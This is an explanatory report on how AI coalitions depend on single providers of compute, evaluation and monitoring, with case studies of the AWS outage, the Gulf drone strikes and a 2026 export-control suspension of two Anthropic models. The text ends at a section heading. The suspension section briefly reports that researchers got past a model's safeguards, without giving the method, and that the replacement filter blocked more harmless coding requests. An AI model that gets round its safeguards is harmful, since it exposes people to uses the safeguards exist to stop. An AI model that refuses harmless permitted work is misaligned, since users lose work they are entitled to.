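# Dependence on a Single Provider of Shared AI Compute, Evaluation and Monitoring: How to Measure It and What Replacement Would Take

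## Shared AI infrastructure and the parties that depend on it

States, research institutes and companies that cooperate on artificial intelligence often share infrastructure. They pool computing power to train and run models, test models on common platforms, and jointly monitor incidents and data centres. A coalition is a group that relies on the same infrastructure for a common purpose. A provider is the company or state that controls whether a piece of that infrastructure keeps working for the coalition. A withdrawal occurs when a provider, or a government with power over it, ends or restricts the supply. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) starts from one such case, the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models after a US export-control directive. Measuring dependence on a provider means working out which functions would stop without it, and how much time and money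 the coalition would need to replace what it had lost.

### Compute, evaluation and monitoring

Shared compute covers accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), the data centres that house them and the cloud services through which members use them. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 GPUs, is a working example. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the machines that a partnership of mid-sized countries could pool to train models that no member country could afford alone. The paper says in a note that this plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which US companies sell.

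Shared AI infrastructure includes chips, which are the layer people usually count, as well as servers, network equipment, power and cooling, the cloud software that shares the machines among users, and the sign-in service that checks who each user is. If the sign-in service fails, it can lock every member of a coalition out of a data centre that otherwise works. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), written by an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena, separates legal sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction and compliance) from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see the machines' state and act on it. A coalition can have legal sovereignty without operational sovereignty if it owns the building but another firm's staff and software run the data centre.

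A single facility may involve several firms. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists a "sovereign AI cloud" sponsored by Abu Dhabi's government. Oracle operates the cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators, and the local companies Core42 and G42 provide its foundations.

Evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyber attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one test used a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in software called V8. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of them, while the most capable closed models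 (those whose developers keep the weights private) achieved it on an average of 20. Another test put the model into a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

To run the evaluation, the testers needed test tasks, one set of which came from a university, secure computers on which a model could attack a simulated network without reaching a real one, and staff able to judge the results. They also needed access to the models, including closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers don't get. If a developer stops granting such access, the institutes can no longer do that part of the comparison, however many computers and experts they have.

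Monitoring is the continuous observation of models, incidents or data centres, whereas an evaluation takes place at one time. One public example is the Frontier Data Centers database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It covers individual sites, their users and analysis of satellite images. The layers of such a service are data feeds, the software and computers that host the record, and analysts. The data feeds can depend on the same large AI companies that the service tracks. For an earlier database of more than 500 GPU clusters, since retired, Epoch's staff found candidates through Google's search interface and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract their names from news articles, then searched for the details by hand.

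### What counts as a dependency

A function depends on another party when it cannot run at its required level without an input from that party. Dependency is specific to a function and its required level of service, so the same contract can create a dependency for one task but not for another. For example, a coalition might need a provider's largest cluster to train a model but have many other places to run a small one.

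Most purchases create no dependency in this sense, because the buyer can turn to another seller before the work suffers. Whether a purchase creates one depends on how hard the supplier is to replace in the time available, and the price or size of the contract is a poor guide to that. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) names four conditions that together make reliance on a provider most dangerous: the service matters, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the customer has no effective way to have them reviewed. The paper is about human rights in the European Union, but the same conditions apply here. The first two determine whether a dependency exists, while the other two affect how much warning the customer will get and whether it can contest a withdrawal of the service.

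When parties are interdependent, each would lose something it needs if the relationship ended. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of optical components for AI chips, where a French firm specialises in the base material, an Israeli one in wafers, and an American and a Swedish one in lasers. Liu calls this balanced interdependence and expects it to deter coercion, in contrast to cases where one side uses its position against the other, as the United States did when it cut China off from chip-design software. Liu also describes a case where mutual need did not prevent restrictions. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, although it had customers there to lose, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Mutual need may make a provider less likely to withdraw, but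 it would not keep the function running if the provider withdrew anyway.

Market concentration describes a whole market rather than any one buyer's dependence on a supplier. Marciniak points out that customers may have several AI models to choose from that all run on the same cloud or the same make of accelerator, so a market with plenty of choice can still have a common supplier. A coalition may also depend heavily on a tiny supplier, such as the one team that maintains its test tasks, and not at all on a very large one whose products it never uses.

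Abecassis and colleagues use "dependency" more broadly. They include a frontier state's power to cut off service, copy sensitive data, build its own values into models and impose worse terms of trade. They contrast dependency with "weakness", the condition of a state that avoids foreign systems and falls behind those that use them. The broader definition is useful for national strategy, but the narrower one is easier to use for estimating what would stop if a provider withdrew, because an analyst can check it function by function.

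### Who controls the world's AI compute

The best-known figures give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues, writing for a group of institutions that includes Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, published them in November 2025 as shares that each power "controls". But the Epoch AI page they link to measures where GPU clusters are located, not who controls them. It reported that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance, with China second at 15%.

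CNAS states in its 2026 index that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The index cites the same Epoch page, and 90 is the sum of that page's 75 and 15, so this is not a second measurement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index for the claim that two countries "control" about 90%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also writes of control, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) refers to location, as Epoch does, and puts almost three-quarters of advanced clusters "on American soil". Agreement among these publications adds little to Epoch's evidence.

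That evidence also rests on incomplete data, covering an estimated 10–20% of global cluster performance as of March 2025, though Epoch believed the distribution to be broadly representative. Staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese values as lower bounds. Absolute numbers also show how incomplete the coverage is. Abecassis and colleagues used Epoch's cluster data as of October 2025, which included the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together, or about 1.4 million in total. A few months later, Epoch's count of chip sales put the world total above 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

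A newer estimate starts from customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports in an October 2026 entry that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Because the method has changed, the drop from 15% to 10% doesn't show that China's share fell. China's share is also the least certain of these numbers because so many of its chips are smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

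Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares count compute by owner, so a data centre that Amazon owns in Germany counts as American, though it would count as German by location. The companies that use the compute may be different again. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both own very little of that hardware and rent it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains.

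For a coalition, each of these counts points to a different way of losing supply. Location shows which government can act on the site. Ownership shows which company can shut members out and which government can reach that company from abroad; Liu notes that the US CLOUD Act extends to data outside the United States if it sits on American-owned servers. The origin of the chips matters for spare parts and future orders. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a country which builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the same dependence in the US programme to export AI, where partners decide how to configure a system and what rules govern it, but the underlying chips,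 frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or control.

None of these shares measures how dependent a particular coalition is. A coalition could get all its compute from a country with only 5% of the world's stock and have to stop work as soon as a single provider left.

### An invented coalition

This example uses a hypothetical coalition, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Its members share a pool of 100,000 accelerators, all of one type so that each counts equally. Three providers supply the pool, and each also supports either evaluation or monitoring.

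| Provider | Accelerators | Other function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | Runs an evaluation platform |
| B | 25,000 | Runs a second evaluation platform |
| C | 15,000 | Hosts the monitoring registry |
| Total | 100,000 | |

The coalition's essential need is 55,000 accelerators. Essential need is the minimum level of service a coalition requires to fulfill its purpose, and it is normally well below what members use when full service is available. The other 45,000 accelerators do work that members would miss but could give up.

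The pool's size is realistic for a group of mid-sized countries. It is about four times the size of JUPITER, or about the size of one of the five "gigafactories" the European Union plans, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. It is still small compared with the industry. If its accelerators were H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's stock, and OpenAI alone used about seventeen times as many at the end of 2025.

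Suppose that one of the three providers withdraws. An analyst has to establish what stops, how soon, what remains and what replacement takes.

The effect of losing a provider depends on everything it supplies. If the coalition lost A, it would lose 60,000 accelerators and an evaluation platform together. C supplies the fewest accelerators but is the only host of the registry, so ranking providers by accelerator count would put the sole provider of the monitoring function last. The table lists only what each provider supplies directly, not what A, B and C themselves rely on.

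A function's time to survive is how long it can continue after the input is lost. Jobs on A's machines might end within minutes. If members keep copies of the registry, they could work from the last one for a while after C's departure, though they would trust it less over time. A ban on new chips would leave the installed ones running and would cause harm only as they failed or aged.

The shortfall is the essential need minus the capacity left after losing a provider. The coalition's essential need is 55,000 accelerators. Losing A leaves 40,000, which is 15,000 too few. Losing B leaves 75,000 and losing C leaves 85,000, both of which are enough. This calculation assumes that the remaining machines can take over the work, which is not always true. Cruzes rates batch analysis as the most portable kind of AI workload and training as the least, because training needs thousands of accelerators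 to stay tightly synchronised. For a large training run, 25,000 accelerators at B and 15,000 at C may be less useful than 40,000 in one place.

Replacement takes time, and the time to recover is how long the coalition needs to restore the lost input or put a working substitute in place. The resources it needs depend on what the coalition chooses to rebuild. Like-for-like replacement of A means another 60,000 accelerators and a new evaluation platform. Functional replacement covers only the essential need, which for compute is 15,000 accelerators, a quarter as many.

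## Withdrawal of a provider, and how it differs from an outage

A withdrawal happens when someone decides to stop a supply that could have continued. An outage is unplanned and harms the provider as well as its customers, so the provider's engineers start repairs at once. After a withdrawal there may be nothing to repair, and service returns only when the people who made the decision change it or a court overrules them.

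### Forms of withdrawal

A full cut-off, in which the customer loses the whole service, may look just like an outage for the first few minutes, since requests fail in both cases. But engineers can't estimate when the service will return, because its return doesn't depend on a technical repair.

A provider can also keep the current service running but refuse a customer the newest version. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the US government had approved. Unlike in an outage, customers who are refused a new model keep the service they already have. For most of them the loss builds up slowly as others move ahead, but an institute that exists to test new models is affected on the first day.

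Deliberately degraded service is harder to recognise than outright withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded for years, until 2000. A compute provider could do something similar by moving a coalition's jobs down the queue. Members would see longer waits, which ordinary congestion also causes, and might have to compare their waits with other customers' to find out whether the delay was deliberate. A provider has little reason to hide the cause when the slowdown is accidental.

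When a provider imposes new conditions, only customers who accept them can keep using the service, whereas an outage doesn't usually divide customers in this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that, with that model, the company began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A coalition member whose own rules forbid such retention would have to give up the model while other members went on using it.

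A provider may also leave for business reasons, by closing a product, running out of money or selling itself. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier AI companies commercially fragile because they invest far more than they earn, and much of that money is borrowed. They think another company would probably buy a failing developer, though running costs and the pace of development would change. Unlike an outage, a commercial exit can come with months of notice, but nobody is working to restore the old service.

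A legal order can produce any of these results against the provider's wishes. A provider can work to restore service during an outage, but doing so under a legal order would break the law, however much the provider may want to. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that companies' plans for supplier problems had overlooked this possibility.

### The AWS outage and the Gulf strikes

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a software fault disrupted the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours, according to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring firm ThousandEyes, gives more than 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

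The outage began when DynamoDB, a database service, lost its network address. One AWS program draws up plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address record empty and blocked all later plans. AWS ran three copies for resilience, but the fault arose from how two of them interacted. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but other systems had built up backlogs that took until the afternoon to clear.

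Virtual servers already running kept running, although customers couldn't reliably start new ones. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some users could not sign in to the management console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift relied on a system in Virginia to check their credentials.

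At the start of March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged infrastructure near a facility in Bahrain. The strikes destroyed equipment, and w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes the company on structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region a second time that month, and AWS again asked customers to move their work elsewhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

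AWS wanted its customers back online in both cases, and it still had working sites elsewhere to offer them.

### Backup with the same provider

Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes in the Emirates disabled two of the three zones at once, so the standard backup plans failed. Customers with a copy in a distant region were better placed, but such a copy doesn't help if AWS itself stops serving the customer, because AWS controls access to both regions.

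| Event | Backup in another zone | Backup in another region of the same provider | Backup with another provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Little help, as the fault affected regional services | Mostly worked, apart from some sign-ins | Worked if it did not itself rely on AWS |
| Strikes in the Emirates, March 2026 | One zone of three escaped the strikes | Available | Available |
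| Withdrawal of everything a provider supplies | No help | No help | Works unless the same decision covers it |

In the invented coalition, suppose provider A keeps its 60,000 accelerators at three sites of 20,000 each. If drones destroyed two of the sites, the coalition would still have 60,000 accelerators, including those of B and C, and would meet its essential need of 55,000. If A withdrew, the coalition would lose all three sites and have only 40,000 accelerators left. If one government had power over both A and B and ordered both to stop, only C's 15,000 would remain. A second provider is therefore a good defence against A's own decisions, but may not protect the coalition from such an order.

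A backup from the same provider can still help when a withdrawal is partial. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost two models but could switch to the company's older ones. Having several sellers of the same model helped much less. Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but a customer with accounts at all three would still have lost access to it.

### The June 2026 suspension

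Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive alerted the administration, and officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, according to the press reports summarised in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former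 White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later said that the Amazon report contained one working demonstration of an attack, and that every other model it tested could produce the same one, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company confidentially and without first publishing a rule. Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other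 countries of concern would obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Within hours of the directive, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

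The legal basis was new. The government had used export controls on AI chips before, and a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country under a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, and finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein considered the legal basis at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the models had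 already been unavailable for 11 days, so even a strong case would not have prevented the interruption.

Some customers first had to find out where they were using the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommended checking sales platforms and coding tools that might call Fable 5 in the background, and any software that adopts the latest model automatically. It also warned that switching to another model might require a new review of data-handling rules and commitments to clients, so even an available substitute could take time to put into use.

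On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions and that governments and companies abroad still did not know when they would get access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

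The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for testing. It had also trained a new filter for Fable 5, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Customers therefore regained a service that was worse for some tasks. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

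### How much an 18-day suspension can show

The case is good evidence that a government can cut off its allies' access to a running AI service within hours, over the provider's objections. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the government had published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies, and that customers usually had no contractual remedy. The suspension also went further than the order required, because Anthropic could not tell one group of customers from another. A coalition assessing its exposure would therefore have to ask which groups of customers a provider can technically separate, as well as what a government might forbid.

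The case is much weaker evidence about how a coalition would cope with losing a provider. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it, although Anthropic says it had reached hundreds of millions of people, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped mid-task. Customers also had good alternatives from Anthropic and its competitors. No accelerators, data centres or stored results were lost.

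A coalition also cannot use the 18 days as a recovery time for planning. Service came back because two parties reached an agreement. If the talks had failed, customers would have had to make lasting arrangements, and the episode does not show how long those would have taken or what they would have cost. The breadth of the shutdown may even have shortened it, since American customers had as much reason as foreign ones to press for its end. An order that a provider could apply to foreigners alone might last longer.

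### Control of network hubs

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can use it to coerce others. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the argument, the state can cut adversaries off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch the traffic that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure.

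Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They treat the June directive as the closing of a chokepoint. The description fits in that Washington had legal power over the company and the company controlled access to the model. The directive fits less well as a case of coercion, since Lutnick's stated aim was to keep a capability from foreign military intelligence, and he made no demand of the allied governments that lost access. Those governments still lost as much as they would have if the aim had been to coerce them.

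The panopticon effect matters more for evaluation and monitoring than for raw compute. A company that runs a coalition's evaluation platform may be able to see which models the members test and how the models perform, and the host of a monitoring registry may see which incidents the members are investigating. The two effects also conflict, because a state that cuts off its customers can no longer learn from their traffic. A coalition might keep its service for years for that reason, but with less confidentiality.

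### The cost of withdrawing

There is some truth to the objection that a provider will seldom withdraw because it would lose revenue and trust. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might now be less enthusiastic. Shares in Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models customers can run on their own machines, closed 33% higher on the Monday after the order, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports that experts also warned in an open letter that the restriction harmed security by weakening American defenders without much hindering adversaries.

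Several commentators expected customers to leave. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said countries would probably turn to Chinese products. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that "coercion invites exit", citing Europe's decision to build Galileo because it might be denied access to GPS. This evidence is mostly predictions and statements of intent, and a share price reflects what investors expect, so none of it shows how many customers actually moved.

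The objection is the strongest reason to expect a steady supply when the company that would lose the revenue also makes the decision. A profitable cloud provider has a strong reason to keep a large customer. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic bore most of the immediate cost. Officials had to weigh a possible loss of trust, spread over years and many companies, against what they saw as an urgent threat. They acted within a day or so of Amazon's warning. The harm to American industry probably helped shorten the suspension, but it did not prevent it.

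The power to withdraw a service could also weaken with repeated use. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI either. Their argument concerns the long run, and a coalition that loses a service this month still has to manage without it until a substitute exists.

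There is too little evidence to estimate how often governments use such power. Greenberg Traurig describes the June directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, and one case isn't enough to estimate how likely another is. Cases from other industries, such as Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip-making chemicals, show that governments also restrict supplies to friendly countries, but nobody knows how many disputes ended without a restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the precedent to spread, citing reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. They add that China could restrict its own companies' future models.

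Any count from public records would probably be too low. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. A count of legal orders would also miss OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, because the company limited the release at the government's request.

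## How planners map dependencies in critical infrastructure and defence

A coalition can work out in advance which functions would stop if a provider withdrew, even though nobody can say how likely that is. Planners for power, water and transport do this with a dependency map, which records what each function needs, who supplies it and how long the function can continue without that supply. Financial supervisors build similar maps from contracts, and armed forces build them from missions.

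### From a function to its suppliers

*What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduces communities to the subject. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, began mapping dependencies region by region in 2009. Breor (2018), writing for the department in *Assessing Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, counts more than 80 of these assessments. They are voluntary, and each typically takes a year. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, led the analysis for dozens of them and has studied disruptions at major data centres (Argonne National Laboratory, 2021).

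Analysts first ask the people who will use the assessment what decisions they face, then choose the functions and facilities whose loss would do the most harm. They must also specify the level of service required, so that they can later tell whether a loss matters. For example, "evaluation" is too vague to map, so they might specify "testing a new model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, with results due within two weeks of getting access to the model". From that, they can work out how many computers and experts the coalition needs, and by when.

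The analysts then list the inputs. They interview the people who run each facility, asking the same questions everywhere so that they can compare the answers, and often walk round the site to see where its utilities come in. For the cyber test, they would list obvious needs such as test tasks and secure computers, as well as electricity, the sign-in service and software licences, which are often forgotten because they always work.

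Planners then trace each supplier's own suppliers. Breor calls a direct link between supplier and user a first-order dependency, and a link one step further back a second-order dependency. The AWS outage of October 2025 exposed a second-order dependency for Redshift customers outside Virginia, because Redshift relied on a credential check there.

Mapping only direct suppliers can miss the strongest dependencies. *Managing Critical Infrastructure Interdependence through Economic Input-Output Methods* used models of the US economy to look for hidden links between infrastructure sectors. The strongest links were often two or three steps up the supply chain, and between transport and power generation they were up to ten times as large as the direct ones. These models track payments between industries, which are only a rough guide to what a disruption would stop, since a cheap part can be essential.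 The models are therefore more useful for deciding which links to investigate.

For every input, the analysts also record the backup and how long it lasts. According to Breor, they ask a facility how soon its work suffers after it loses a service, how badly, for how long, and what measures it has in place. CISA's *Implement*, another part of the primer, adds whether the backup itself depends on other services, whether many other customers count on the same backup provider, and, if so, who gets served first. A standby contract for 20,000 accelerators might be of little use if ten other organisations hold the same contract and all lose the same main provider on the same day.

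Finally, the analysts check the map. Breor describes two kinds of analysis that they can compare. The top-down analysis models a whole network to show, for example, which areas lose power when a substation fails. The bottom-up analysis uses the interviews to show what would happen to each facility in those areas. Owners and operators also review and correct the lists of critical assets.

Operators can answer questions about equipment better than questions about how a provider might withdraw its service. An engineer knows how many hours of diesel the generator has, but probably not which government could order the cloud provider to stop. A coalition that wants to map the risk of withdrawal would also have to interview the people who negotiate its contracts, and probably a lawyer who knows the law in the provider's home country.

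### Four classes of dependency

Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* sorts dependencies into four classes, and CISA's primer uses the same ones.

| Class | What creates the dependency | CISA's example | Example in shared AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Goods or services from other infrastructure | A water facility needs chemicals and electricity | A data centre needs power, cooling and spare accelerators |
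| Cyber | Information that others produce or manage | A fuel terminal needs IT systems for its billing | An evaluation platform needs a sign-in service |
| Geographic | A shared location | Gas, electricity and water lines run along the same strip of land | Two data centres stand on the same flood plain |
| Logical | Economic, policy or human factors | New rules for chemical companies affect the industries that use chemicals | An export licence determines who can use a model |

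Most withdrawals belong in the last row, logical dependencies. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the servers, the network and the sign-in service all still worked, so a map of physical and cyber links would have shown nothing wrong. Infrastructure planners also have the least practice with this class. Breor describes data collection expanding from physical dependencies to cyber and geographic ones, but does not list logical ones. Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), a newsletter from George Mason University, sets out what to look for in logical dependencies upstream, downstream and within an organisation.

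The invented coalition can serve as a small example. Suppose an analyst maps its monitoring registry, which provider C hosts, and interviews the staff.

| Input to the registry | Class | Supplier | Backup | How long work can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage | Physical | C | Members' own weekly copies | Two weeks |
| Sign-in service | Cyber | A | The same copies | Two weeks |
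| Incident reports | Cyber | AI developers | Press reports | A month, with gaps |
| Permission to serve every member | Logical | C's government | The same copies | Two weeks |

The original list of what each provider supplies did not include A under monitoring. But the map shows that members sign in to C's registry through a service that A runs, so if A withdrew, they would lose access to the registry even if C was still willing and able to host it. Three of the four rows also rely on one backup. If its copies open only in C's software, all three rows are wrong. Someone can check this in an afternoon by opening a copy on a machine that neither A nor C controls.

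### Registers that the law requires

American regional assessments depend on volunteers. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to do much of the mapping themselves. Each must keep a register of its contracts for IT services.

The EU has standard templates for the register. A bank enters the provider that signed the contract, that provider's ultimate parent, and the functions that the service supports. For each function, it records whether the function is critical and the target time for restoring it. For services that support critical functions, it also records how hard the provider would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists, and whether the bank has identified an alternative. It lists subcontractors by their position in the supply chain, but only those whose failure would disrupt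 a service that a critical function needs.

A single bank's register can't show whether other banks rely on the same supplier. Supervisors combined the registers to find shared suppliers and decide which were critical to the whole sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes collecting the registers as the first step. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the supervisors then applied four criteria from the act. They considered how much a large failure at the provider would disrupt the financial system, how important the institutions relying on it are, how much those institutions need it for critical functions (directly or through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace.

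On 18 November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities published a list of 19 critical technology providers to the financial sector. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the list includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Each listed provider has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

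Britain has a similar regime under a 2023 law, but the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as "critical third parties". It first designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Bank of England and two other financial regulators have jointly overseen since 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury added five more in November, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

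National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) reports that British regulators can gather information from a designated company and make and enforce rules for it, but only for the services it provides to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The law does not limit the number of designations, so the Treasury could add AI developers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has said the Treasury may need to do so as financial firms use more AI.

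The two lists overlap heavily. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the British and European authorities signed a memorandum on working together in January 2026. Both regimes mainly address failures, such as a cyber attack or an outage that hits hundreds of banks at once, and give supervisors much less help if a provider withdraws its service. The companies the Treasury designated are local subsidiaries, including Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. A British regulator can enforce rules against them, but it can't overrule a US government order to their American parents.

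Pooling registers is the most useful practice for a coalition to copy. Each member could fill in the same short form listing the services it relies on, and a small secretariat could combine the forms. A member might then discover that six others plan to use the same backup supplier.

### The British government's missing map

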